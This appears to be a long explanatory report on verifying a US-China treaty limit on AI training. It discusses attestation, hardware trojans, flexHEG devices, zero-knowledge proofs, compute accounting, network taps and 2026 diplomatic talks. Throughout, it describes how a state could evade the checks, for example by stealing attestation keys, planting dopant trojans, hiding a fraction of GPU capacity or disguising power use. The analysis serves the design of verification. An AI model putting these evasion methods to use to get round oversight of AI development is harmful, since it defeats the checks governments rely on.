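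Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so this danger is greater for China. If China trained on their chips, the United States could be fairly confident that China didn't hold the vendors' keys, though it would still have to worry about cheap physical attacks on machines that China owns. China couldn't have the same confidence about American data centres. Asking for attestations from two vendors wouldn't help if the same government could pressure both.

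Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable, and suggests involving more keys. A valid report might, for example, need one signature under an American certificate and another under a Chinese one, so that neither government could forge both. But the same server would have to hold both keys, and an owner who opened it might extract them.

A state can also add a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change, to a chip during manufacture. The trojan might make the chip's random numbers predictable, so that someone who knew about the change could guess the attestation key. Or it might reduce the count of operations whenever a particular number appeared in the input. The report would still have a valid signature and the correct measurement.

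Inspectors can look for trojans by removing a chip's layers one at a time and comparing photographs of them with the design. This works best if the trojan adds parts to the chip, but some trojans don't. Manufacturers make transistors by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Researchers have shown that changing the dopants in selected transistors can make a circuit misbehave without changing its layout. Cankaya describes such changes as nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

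O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for an attacker to find the right part of a finished chip, but also harder for an inspector to find a trojan. A state that controls the design already knows where everything is, so complexity hinders it less than it hinders inspectors. The most thorough inspection also destroys the chip, so inspectors can take apart a sample but not the chips that will be used for training.

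A state can intercept a shipment of chips between the factory and the data centre and copy their private keys. If the state is the buyer, it can copy the keys without intercepting anything. Inspectors can later install seals and cameras, and the seals will protect the machines, but the state will already have copies of the keys outside the building.

A country with its own chip industry can do without foreign vendors. If China trained the model on Chinese-designed accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and those chips signed attestations, the certificates would lead back to a Chinese company. The signatures could be mathematically as strong as American ones, but the Chinese government can direct the company at the root of trust, so an American verifier would in effect be taking the prover's word. China has the same reason to reject an American root of trust.

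Putting an American processor next to the Chinese accelerator wouldn't solve this. The processor could attest to the training program and count the operations it sent to the accelerator, but it couldn't detect any other work the accelerator did.

Chinese companies already sell some of this technology. Gloria Z lists Tencent, Google and Microsoft among the cloud providers that rent out protected virtual machines, and says that these services often use custom hardware or Intel and AMD processors. Attestation from a Chinese-made accelerator could help a Chinese customer check a cloud company, but a foreign inspectorate would have no reason to accept it.

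A state can also buy the same servers, copy the seals and sensors, and practise an attack in secret until it works reliably. Cankaya acknowledges this problem, which weakens the usual argument about covert adversaries because a failure in a private laboratory carries no risk of exposure. Some risk remains even after practice. If an attack works 99 times out of 100, a state that uses it on 100 servers still has a 63% chance of at least one failure. But this deters only a state that has to attack many machines. It wouldn't deter a state that holds a vendor's key, because that state doesn't have to attack any machines.

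### Thirty years of measuring warheads

Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. Researchers have therefore built information barriers, devices that analyse the radiation and show only a pass or a fail.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain that the host must be sure the measuring device can't leak a secret, and the inspector must be sure the host hasn't hidden a switch in it that turns a fail into a pass. A chip that attested to training in a rival's data centre would have to meet the same two requirements.

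| Device | Developer | What it checks | Main electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Properties of the nuclear material | A 16-bit Intel processor |
| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories | Whether the radiation matches that of a reference warhead | Two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure |
| UK-Norway Initiative's second prototype | Britain and Norway | The ratio of two kinds of plutonium | An 8-bit microcontroller |
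| IBX II | Kütt and Glaser | Whether the radiation matches that of a reference object | The 8-bit processor of an Apple IIe |

Brookhaven began work on CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) in the late 1980s. Its designers put the digital electronics on a single custom-made circuit board. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, some of them from a Russian research institute, examined the design in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (2001). According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, the American government had used CIVET in exercises to verify warheads and warhead components.

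Sandia built TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, around 2000. It had two computers separated by a physical barrier. One analysed the secret measurements and the other communicated with the user.

These devices could make the measurements, but they didn't gain both sides' trust. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had successfully demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a secret warhead and whose result an inspector would accept with high confidence. They blamed distrust of the electronics, which were complex and often proprietary. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (2020), Polack, Brubaker and colleagues also concluded, from exercises with Russia and Britain, that it is hard to establish trust in a device with a microprocessor and a lot of built-in software.

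Polack and colleagues also report that only one radiation detector had ever been used in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Inspectors under the New START treaty used this detector, a simple neutron counter, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. It had far fewer secrets to protect than a device that examines a warhead.

Some researchers responded by using much simpler electronics, or none. Kütt and Glaser chose a processor from the 1970s because nobody then would have planted a trojan to defeat an inspection device that didn't yet exist. The processor has about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped its complete circuit. Their prototype could detect subtle differences between radioactive test objects in two to three minutes.

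In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. They used neutrons and special detectors, but no electronics. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes another method that protects the secret information without electronics or software.

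Neither solution would work for AI training, which needs processors with billions of transistors and leaves no physical object to compare with a reference. The nuclear record is therefore a strong reason to expect that building an AI chip two rivals both trust will be hard. But it may be less hard than that record suggests. Polack and colleagues note that no treaty had allowed measurements to confirm that a warhead was present, so no government had ever had to choose between an imperfect device and no agreement.

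### An open processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it is possible to build hardware that rivals can share. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they propose a device that would inspect AI developers and report only whether they were following the rules. Ideally, they say, a trusted third party would do this, but it would be extremely hard to find an organisation that every major power trusted.

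The flexHEG design puts one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data going to or from the AI chips passes through this processor, which can examine, encrypt and sign it. For example, the guarantee processors across a cluster would each count the operations on their own chips and send one another signed totals. Together they could then sign a claim that a training run stayed below 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact number.

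If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the signing key. The same circuit could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

Petrie and colleagues try to deal with every route described above. The guarantee processor's design and software would be open source. International monitors would oversee the factories that made it, and experts from each side would take apart samples to check that they matched the design. If the device also enforced rules, changing those rules would require signatures from several states.

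They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but say that very strong physical security and good verification software could take several years. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more optimistic about one version. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips. But they also called computing infrastructure that both rivals trust "a tall order".

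Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to use existing enclaves, seals and cameras, and concede that these would not be entirely trustworthy. Governments might rely on them for a while if they had nothing better.

The hardest part of the plan is showing that the factory made what the design describes. Inspectors can compare a chip with the published design, but they could miss a change to the dopants. Openness wasn't enough for the British and Norwegian device either. Its designers published the circuit diagrams and software, but Kütt and Glaser still found no widely accepted system.

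The enclosure is also hard to design. O'Gara and colleagues explain that much of the research on protecting chips concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. AI chips use hundreds of watts, so their enclosures must release heat while keeping probes out. False alarms could also put chips out of service. If each of 100,000 enclosures mistakenly wiped its key just once a century, the cluster would still lose about three chips a day until someone replaced or reset them.

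Gloria Z also considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with using enclaves for AI treaties, but thinks it is worth the effort to overcome. Gloria Z says that trust in the vendors' keys has no settled solution. Even if an auditor were let into the factory, everyone else would still have to trust the auditor.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security chips, and companies have put some open designs into commercial products such as Chromebooks. Gloria Z expects other hardware to follow, as cryptographic methods and the Linux operating system did when many people who distrusted one another came to depend on them.

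A physically unclonable function might reduce the problem of vendor keys. This is a circuit that derives a secret from tiny, random differences between chips, so the manufacturer doesn't have to choose the secret and fuse it in. Inspectors from both countries could record each chip's identity when it left the factory, so neither country would need a certificate from the vendor. But this would establish only which chip signed a report, and the rest of the chip might still contain a trojan.

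Gloria Z gives no date for any of this and relies on commercial demand to pay for much of the work. AI companies already sell private services that run in enclaves, so they have good reason to fix many of the enclaves' flaws. But their customers mostly worry about dishonest cloud companies, and Gloria Z admits that a company gains little by also protecting customers against a state that can alter chips in the factory. Governments would probably have to pay for that protection themselves.

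### Checking each other's results

Cankaya advises the field to give much lower priority to chips that both sides can trust. One reason is the nuclear record, on which Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronic systems. The other is that new AI hardware takes years to develop and may be needed sooner. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the machines it monitors.

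Under this plan, each side trusts only its own hardware. Suppose the United States wants to check part of a training run in a Chinese data centre. Devices on the network have already recorded hashes of the traffic, and China has kept the original data. The check takes place in a small guarded room inside the data centre:

1. The room contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. They have different hardware, software and suppliers.
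2. The United States sends in the hashes it wants to check, over an optical fibre that carries signals in only one direction.
3. China supplies the matching data. Each computer confirms that the data fits the hashes, then repeats the calculation.
4. The computers compare their conclusions. Nothing leaves the room unless they agree, and then only a short result that both countries have approved in advance.

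A trojan in one country's computer isn't enough to cheat. China would have to corrupt the American computer as well as its own to get a false result out of the room, and the United States would have to pass any secret out through an output that the Chinese computer checks.

The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, which split a signal or block it in one direction. A basic splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, so an inspector can check under a microscope that it has no circuits where a trojan could hide.

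The American computer might still smuggle out secrets through the timing or colour of its light pulses. A Chinese device therefore resends each message with fresh pulses at different times. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the American computer, which checks that China hasn't changed the message.

Replaying training takes a lot of computing power, and perhaps neither country has fast chips that it fully trusts. Cankaya suggests giving the heavy computation to an untrusted GPU controlled by a simple trusted device. The trusted device sends the GPU the inputs but not the result that the prover claimed, then compares the two results itself, so a corrupted GPU can't just return the answer the prover wants. This protection might fail if the prover had altered the GPU, because the prover also supplies the inputs and could hide the desired answer in them. The verifier should therefore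 get the GPU from a supplier that the prover can't influence.

Finding enough independent suppliers could be difficult. O'Gara and colleagues report that a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Computers sold under different brands might contain parts from the same factory. This concentration matters less for the simple trusted devices, which don't need the latest technology.

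Polack and colleagues had already suggested a similar arrangement for warhead detectors. Two countries could supply alternate modules in a chain, so that each controlled the inputs and outputs of the other's modules. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* applies the same idea to a single device by having different parties supply its hardware and software.

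Cankaya's plan puts a rival's programmable computer in a room with the model's weights and training data, so its greatest risk is to the prover's secrets. Cankaya says that leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter. If the American computer deliberately returns a wrong result, the comparison fails, and that failure reveals one bit of information even though nothing else leaves the room. The two countries would have to agree on how many failures to allow before investigating.

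The timetable also looks optimistic. Cankaya's working draft leaves open how to install the equipment securely, how to power it, and how to raise an alarm that the other side can't block. Monitoring a training run is harder than monitoring a finished model because the servers exchange far more data. Engineers would have to either put the whole cluster behind the monitored links or tap the much faster links inside it, and it isn't yet clear that they can do either at a reasonable cost.

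### What a proof still needs

The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the prover's machines, so the United States could accept one that China computed on its own accelerators, even if they contained trojans. Cankaya's second plan is to replace the guarded room with proofs if they become practical for large models.

The verifier still needs a trustworthy computer to check the proof. A trojan in that computer could make it accept a false proof, or make its random numbers predictable, so that the prover could know in advance which steps the verifier would check. This is much easier to guard against than trojans in thousands of GPUs in another country, because the verifier can use a domestic computer or repeat the check on several computers from different makers. The verifier can also generate a 256-bit random seed without a chip, by rolling an ordinary die 100 times.

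The prover has a similar worry if it uses foreign chips. If China used American GPUs to generate the random numbers that mask its weights, and the United States could predict those numbers, the proof might reveal the weights. China should therefore get the random numbers from a source it trusts. It could still use the American GPUs for the rest of the work, provided they had no way to send data out.

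A proof also needs an accurate record of what the machines ran. In the June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the network tap provides that record. Under a treaty, the tap would be one country's electronic device in the other's data centre, so the two sides would again face the problem of trusting a chip.

Cankaya would solve this by making the tap as simple as possible and checking it the same way as the computers in the guarded room. Ideally, each tap would contain several small processors from different supply chains, which would hash the same traffic and compare the results. They would send out only the hashes, over a split fibre that gave both countries a copy. China could recompute each hash from its own record of the traffic to make sure the tap hadn't leaked anything. The United States could keep the hashes and later require China to prove that its claimed training run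 matched them.

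## Training limits in a treaty between rival states

Suppose China proves that one of its training runs used fewer than 10^25 operations and matched the traffic on the cluster's network. China could still have trained a larger model in another building. To rely on the treaty, the United States has to know that China describes its declared runs truthfully, that those runs obey the limit, and that China has done too little undeclared computation to train a forbidden model. Gloria Z calls these requirements accuracy, policy-adherence and completeness.

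*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way, but splits completeness into two tasks. The verifier has to account for the machines in known data centres and make sure there are no secret data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

An attestation or a proof can support accuracy. Once the verifier knows how many operations a run used, it can easily compare the number with 10^25. (Other rules would be harder to check. Cankaya suggests that states might also ban uses such as covert influence campaigns, and a count of operations would be no help with those.)

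Neither trusted hardware nor a cryptographic proof can show that a state has disclosed all its training. A proof about one run doesn't rule out training on other machines. Attestation has the same gap even if nobody has broken the chip or stolen a key, because the operator can start a second protected virtual machine on the same server. As Gloria Z explains, the two virtual machines are isolated from each other, so an attestation from one can't cover what the other is doing. A verifier could therefore miss the second one even after getting an attestation from every chip in the building.

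### One per cent of a data centre

A small amount of undeclared computation can be enough. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, whose owner secretly diverts 1% of the capacity. That is equivalent to 100 GPUs:

100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The target of 10^24 operations is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To reach the 10^25 limit in our example, the owner would need more than three years with the hidden 1% of the data centre, or 116 days with 10%. These figures assume that the GPUs run at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the owner would need about 290 days to reach 10^24 with the hidden 1%.

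The same calculation gives the precision a verifier needs. The table shows the largest share of a country's computing capacity that could go unexplained for a year without being enough for a forbidden run, again assuming full speed.

| GPUs in the country | Limit of 10^24 operations | Limit of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.032% | 0.32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0032% | 0.032% |

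A cheater needs about 32 GPUs for the lower limit and 317 for the higher one, however many chips the country owns. The percentages therefore shrink as the country's total grows, and cheating becomes harder to detect.

### Counting chips and their hours

The verifier must first find the chips. In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any.

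A chip's location could also be checked by having it sign replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But if China extracted the chip's key, a laptop near the server could sign the replies while the chip worked somewhere else.

Both methods need a complete list of chips, but any chips that China hid before the first count would be missing from it. American sales records would help less each year if China bought fewer American chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was placing few orders for NVIDIA's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, while it built up its own chip industry. Inspectors would therefore also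 need access to Chinese chip factories.

After counting the chips, the verifier can calculate how many chip-hours were available and subtract the hours it has confirmed. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 87.6 million GPU-hours available in a year, and a training run of 10^25 operations needs about 2.8 million at full speed. If fewer hours than the run needs remain unconfirmed, the data centre can't have done it alone.

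Training rarely uses a GPU's full speed, which makes a hidden run difficult to rule out. Suppose China's program could run at 45% of full speed, but China declares that it reaches only 40%. On 10,000 GPUs, the difference would provide enough computation for a hidden run of 10^25 operations in about 230 days, and every GPU would appear busy throughout. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast the declared program could have run on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list working this out as an open research problem.

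Small data centres may need inspection too. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a model together. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough for text questions and answers, but too slow for the gradients that machines exchange during ordinary training. The gradients for a model with 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, compared with a few megabytes for a million tokens.

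Decentralised training has since weakened this idea. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged compressed updates only once every 30 steps, and each update was probably one or two gigabytes. A treaty would need a much tighter limit to stop this kind of training, and that limit might slow legitimate services that handle images or video.

### Traffic, power and memory

Network taps can show what known machines are doing between inspections. Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to reproduce every message that leaves a monitored group of servers from the work declared for those servers. The basic equipment already exists. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its network traffic, but those devices don't have to withstand sabotage by the exchange's owner.

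A cheater could try to bypass the taps by sending data through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers should try to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, because stopping them completely would be much harder. That limit could be enough, since sending out the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at one kilobit a second would take 35 years. A cheater would do better to smuggle out a disk, so the guards at the door matter as much as the taps.

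Power readings provide a separate check on the total amount of work. The verifier can compare the data centre's measured electricity use with what the declared work should need. But with 100,000 GPUs, a hidden run of 10^25 operations spread over a year might add only 0.3% to their electricity use. Small errors in the estimate for the declared work could easily hide it.

Gloria Z points out that training and answering questions draw power in different patterns. But Scher and Thiergart think the patterns would be difficult to tell apart if a state tried to disguise one activity as the other. They add that temporary access to the code would help by providing correctly labelled examples. Their case is stronger because a state could practise the disguise on its own servers and meters. Power readings are more useful for finding large discrepancies, such as a supposedly empty hall that uses as much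 electricity as a busy one.

Memory challenges can test whether a machine is idle. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable times. If the data takes up all the memory, there is no room for a model. The operator could cheat by keeping the data on another server, but the machine would then take longer to respond. According to Cankaya, a server needs about 0.1 microseconds to read its own memory and one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server.

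Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. The machines can't do their normal work meanwhile, so a verifier could make such checks only occasionally. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can measure the delays precisely enough to tell one server's memory from another's.

People may be the best source of evidence about secret data centres, where the verifier has no devices. A treaty could protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview engineers, and each country could use its own spies and satellites. Baker and colleagues say these methods need little new technology, but that nobody knows how well they would work. Whether a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government can choose loyal staff and threaten their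 families, so it is probably better than a company at keeping such a secret.

### How close the tools are

Shavit was considering these problems in 2023. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote his view that zero-knowledge methods "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long training runs for models with billions of weights. Scher and Thiergart cite his work when discussing a different approach, in which a verifier repeats part of the declared training in a data centre both sides trust.

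Scher and Thiergart concluded that states with enough political will could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice. They said that most of the technical methods needed years of research, but argued that physical access can often take the place of missing technology. For example, if chips can't reliably report their locations, inspectors can count them in person.

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification. Three depend on technology: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. If three layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation and failed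 independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 97%.

The layers may not fail independently, because a secret data centre with specially made chips could escape all three technical layers at once. Baker and colleagues concede that a state could probably get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress, so an early treaty would rely mainly on people.

They were also pessimistic about proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report their estimate that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

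In their June 2026 design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that this figure was accurate for existing methods, but say that their own would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training. The higher figure is for proving all the training, while the lower one covers only the work a developer does during the run to prepare for later checks, not the proofs themselves. If an auditor checked 1,000 steps at the design's estimated $14,000 each, the proofs would add another $14 million to a $100 million run.

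Even with that addition, the run and its proofs would cost at most about $124 million instead of $50 trillion, mainly because the design checks a random sample. The saving is plausible but unproven, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they have not yet measured the values their system is meant to achieve. It would also apply only to declared runs, so the verifier would still have to count chips.

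Estimates of when each tool could be ready vary widely. Cankaya wants equipment that engineers could install within weeks or months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years, and say that special chips for verification would take six to ten years. Scher and Thiergart allowed only two years to design and test one version of a secure processor for existing AI chips. The six-to-ten-year estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, which probably explains much of the difference.

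Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the tools must exist before negotiations begin, because states usually won't make serious commitments they can't check. They acknowledge a counterexample, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without any system of verification. States can agree to a ban they can't reliably verify, but they then have much less reason to believe that others are obeying it.

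### What a day of audits can establish

Cankaya calculates what existing proofs could achieve if a verifier used them to check AI services, where a finished model answers requests. The calculation uses zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one GPU can make about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs about 10,800.

Suppose a fraction p of the requests broke the rules, and a proof always failed when it covered one of them. For 95% confidence, the verifier finds the value of p at which n random checks would all pass only 5% of the time:

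p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If all 10,800 proofs pass that day, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

| GPUs making proofs | Proofs a day | Share of violations a clean day rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | Above 2.7% |
| 10 | 1,080 | Above 0.28% |
| 100 | 10,800 | Above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | Above 0.0028% |

These percentages don't depend on the number of requests. In Cankaya's example, a country has 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. The 100 GPUs that make the proofs are 0.05% of the total, and they check one request in 1.6 million. Even if a day's checks find no violations, the country could have answered up to 4.7 million forbidden requests that day. That might be acceptable for a rule about mass use, but not for a ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon.

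The figures apply to a finished model with 13 billion weights. The largest models have many times more, and Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much work per proof. That estimate extends a trend from much smaller models.

Checking training this way would take far more computation. The larger Apertus model began with batches of 8.4 million tokens, about 4,100 times as many as in zkLLM's test. If the proving time grew in proportion, 100 GPUs would need about nine hours to prove the predictions for one batch, even for a model with only 13 billion weights. Calculating the gradients takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the predictions, so proving the whole step might take more than a day. Training Apertus took 1.1 million steps. Proofs would therefore have to cover small pieces of steps, as in the June 2026 design.

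A false result also matters more in training than in inference. One forbidden request among billions is a small violation, but a developer can conceal an entire training run by swapping the weights at a single step. A verifier that can rule out more than 0.028% of the steps in the Apertus run being false could still miss about 300 false steps.

Audits of AI services can still help enforce a training limit, because they account for the machines' time. If China says 200,000 GPUs are busy answering requests, the verifier can confirm that nearly all the declared requests are genuine. If the requests are all about the same size and 0.028% of them are false, this would free up about 56 GPUs, which would need more than five years to do 10^25 operations. But the verifier must also show that the genuine requests kept the other GPUs busy, which again requires knowing how fast those GPUs could have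 worked.

### Faults, violations and spies

A failed check might be evidence of cheating, or it might be the result of a broken chip or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya distinguishes three ways for a check to fail when it repeats a calculation on several countries' computers:

- If China can't supply the data that matches a recorded hash, it has failed the check outright. Otherwise it could claim to have lost any file that would incriminate it.
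- If repeating the calculation gives a different result, China may have made a false declaration, but the equipment may also be faulty. The two countries have to investigate.
- If the computers disagree with one another, no result leaves the room, and the disagreement itself requires an investigation.

Accidental failures would be common in a large programme. If one proof in 100,000 failed this way, 10,800 proofs a day would produce a failure about every nine days. If the United States treated each one as a violation, the treaty would be in crisis within a fortnight. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

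Allowing some failures makes the check weaker. If the treaty required an investigation only after more than ten failures in a day, a cheater could pass off some violations as honest faults. A day with ten failures would rule out only violations above about 0.16% of requests, nearly six times the figure for a day with no failures. The two countries would need to test the system together beforehand to learn how often it fails when nobody is cheating.

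The states would also need to agree on what happens after a suspicious failure. Cankaya says the investigation should require more disclosure at each stage until it is clear whether the cause was a fault or a violation, but leaves the details to diplomats. The verifier might first repeat the check on different hardware, then examine the records from just before and after it, and finally inspect the server and question its technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

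But states don't always use the right to investigate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no country has ever invoked the challenge procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A regulator that catches a company breaking the rules can fine it and ask a court to enforce the fine, but no court can make the United States or China pay. If one of them broke the treaty, the other could impose sanctions, restrict exports, or withdraw and start training larger models itself. Withdrawal would hurt the cheater but also end the restraint both sides wanted. The threat is weakest against a government that expects its secret model to give it a decisive lead.

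The verifier therefore has to find the violation before the run ends. A hidden run that takes 116 days would last through at least three monthly inspections. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of finding the run, three would have an 87.5% chance of finding it. An annual inspection might come months after the cheater had finished training and copied the weights elsewhere.

More inspections also give the verifier more opportunities to spy. A government that wanted China's secrets could cause faults on purpose or reject honest explanations to get access to more data. Cankaya proposes that no confidential data leave the monitored building, even encrypted, and that the inspected country be allowed to insist on inspectors from varied backgrounds who watch one another.

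Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce this risk, but the inspectors who count chips and interview engineers could still learn a lot about a country's AI programme. Both governments would probably be especially reluctant to let inspectors into military data centres. If the treaty exempted those sites, one with 10,000 GPUs could do 10^25 operations in under 12 days.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

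The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed to limit training. Their first dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent of the United States and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

Later that month, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration prefers. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two agreements but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

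Neither agreement includes any means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The agreements don't limit either country's development of AI.

The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. The next talks were planned to cover warnings about safety problems, ways of testing advanced systems, and the misuse of AI, but not verification of training. Testing is the closest of these topics, but a test of a finished model doesn't reveal how much computation was used to train it.

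Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The two sides had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

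A treaty on training still looks distant. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before he met Xi, his government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve at present.

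Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the United States and China cooperate on more of the risks that cross their borders.

The incident channel could also lead to some of the rules a treaty would need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Under a training treaty, they would also have to require reports of large training runs, since a government can't declare runs it doesn't know about.

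## How long an attestation or a proof can be relied on

A treaty can last for decades, and the European Commission may have ten years to fine a developer. Suppose the developer of the example model files its evidence in 2026 and a verifier examines it in 2036. By then, someone may have learned how to forge that kind of evidence, so it no longer rules out a lie. Someone may also be able to read the weights or data from material the developer handed over. Truth and secrecy need separate treatment because a developer can often replace weakening evidence before it fails, but can't take back a secret that others have copied.

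### When a thief has the key

When a vendor learns that an attestation key has been stolen, it adds the key's certificate to a public revocation list, and verifiers then refuse new reports signed with that key. The chip's older, genuine reports are harder to deal with because whoever holds the key chooses the date on a report. A thief in 2030 can sign a report dated 2026, and the signature alone won't distinguish it from a genuine one.

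An independent timestamp can separate the two. As soon as the chip signs the report, the developer sends a hash of it to a timestamping service, which records the hash with the date. The chip must have signed the report by that date, but after the verifier sent the random number the report contains. The timestamp and the random number together therefore show roughly when the chip signed it.

A hash chain is safer than having the service sign each timestamp, because someone might steal the service's key too. Each day's entry includes a hash of the previous day's entry, and either several institutions keep copies or a newspaper prints the latest hash once a week. Nobody can then add a report to an earlier day without contradicting the copies or the printed hashes.

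Suppose an outsider steals a key from one of the developer's servers in March 2029 and signs false reports with it in 2030. Somebody notices in 2031, and the vendor revokes the certificate. In 2036 the verifier has four reports signed with that key:

| Report | Independent timestamp | What the verifier can conclude in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from 2026 | 2026 | Reliable, if the theft came later |
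| Genuine, from 2026 | None | Could be a forgery |
| Forged in 2030 but dated 2026 | 2030 | Unreliable |
| Genuine, from 2030 | 2030 | Could be a forgery |

The timestamp lets the verifier keep relying on only the report in the top row, and only if the verifier knows that the theft happened after 2026. The thief may be the only one who knows the date, but the verifier can limit it to the period between the thief's first chance to reach the machine and the first known forgery. If the suspect is an outsider, visitor records or a seal that was intact in 2028 might narrow that range.

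If the suspect owns the server, they could have taken the key on the day the server arrived, so no timestamp can show that an attestation was made before the key was taken. Timestamps are therefore useful to a company checking its employees or to a customer of a guarded cloud, but much less useful to a regulator or treaty inspector who suspects the owner.

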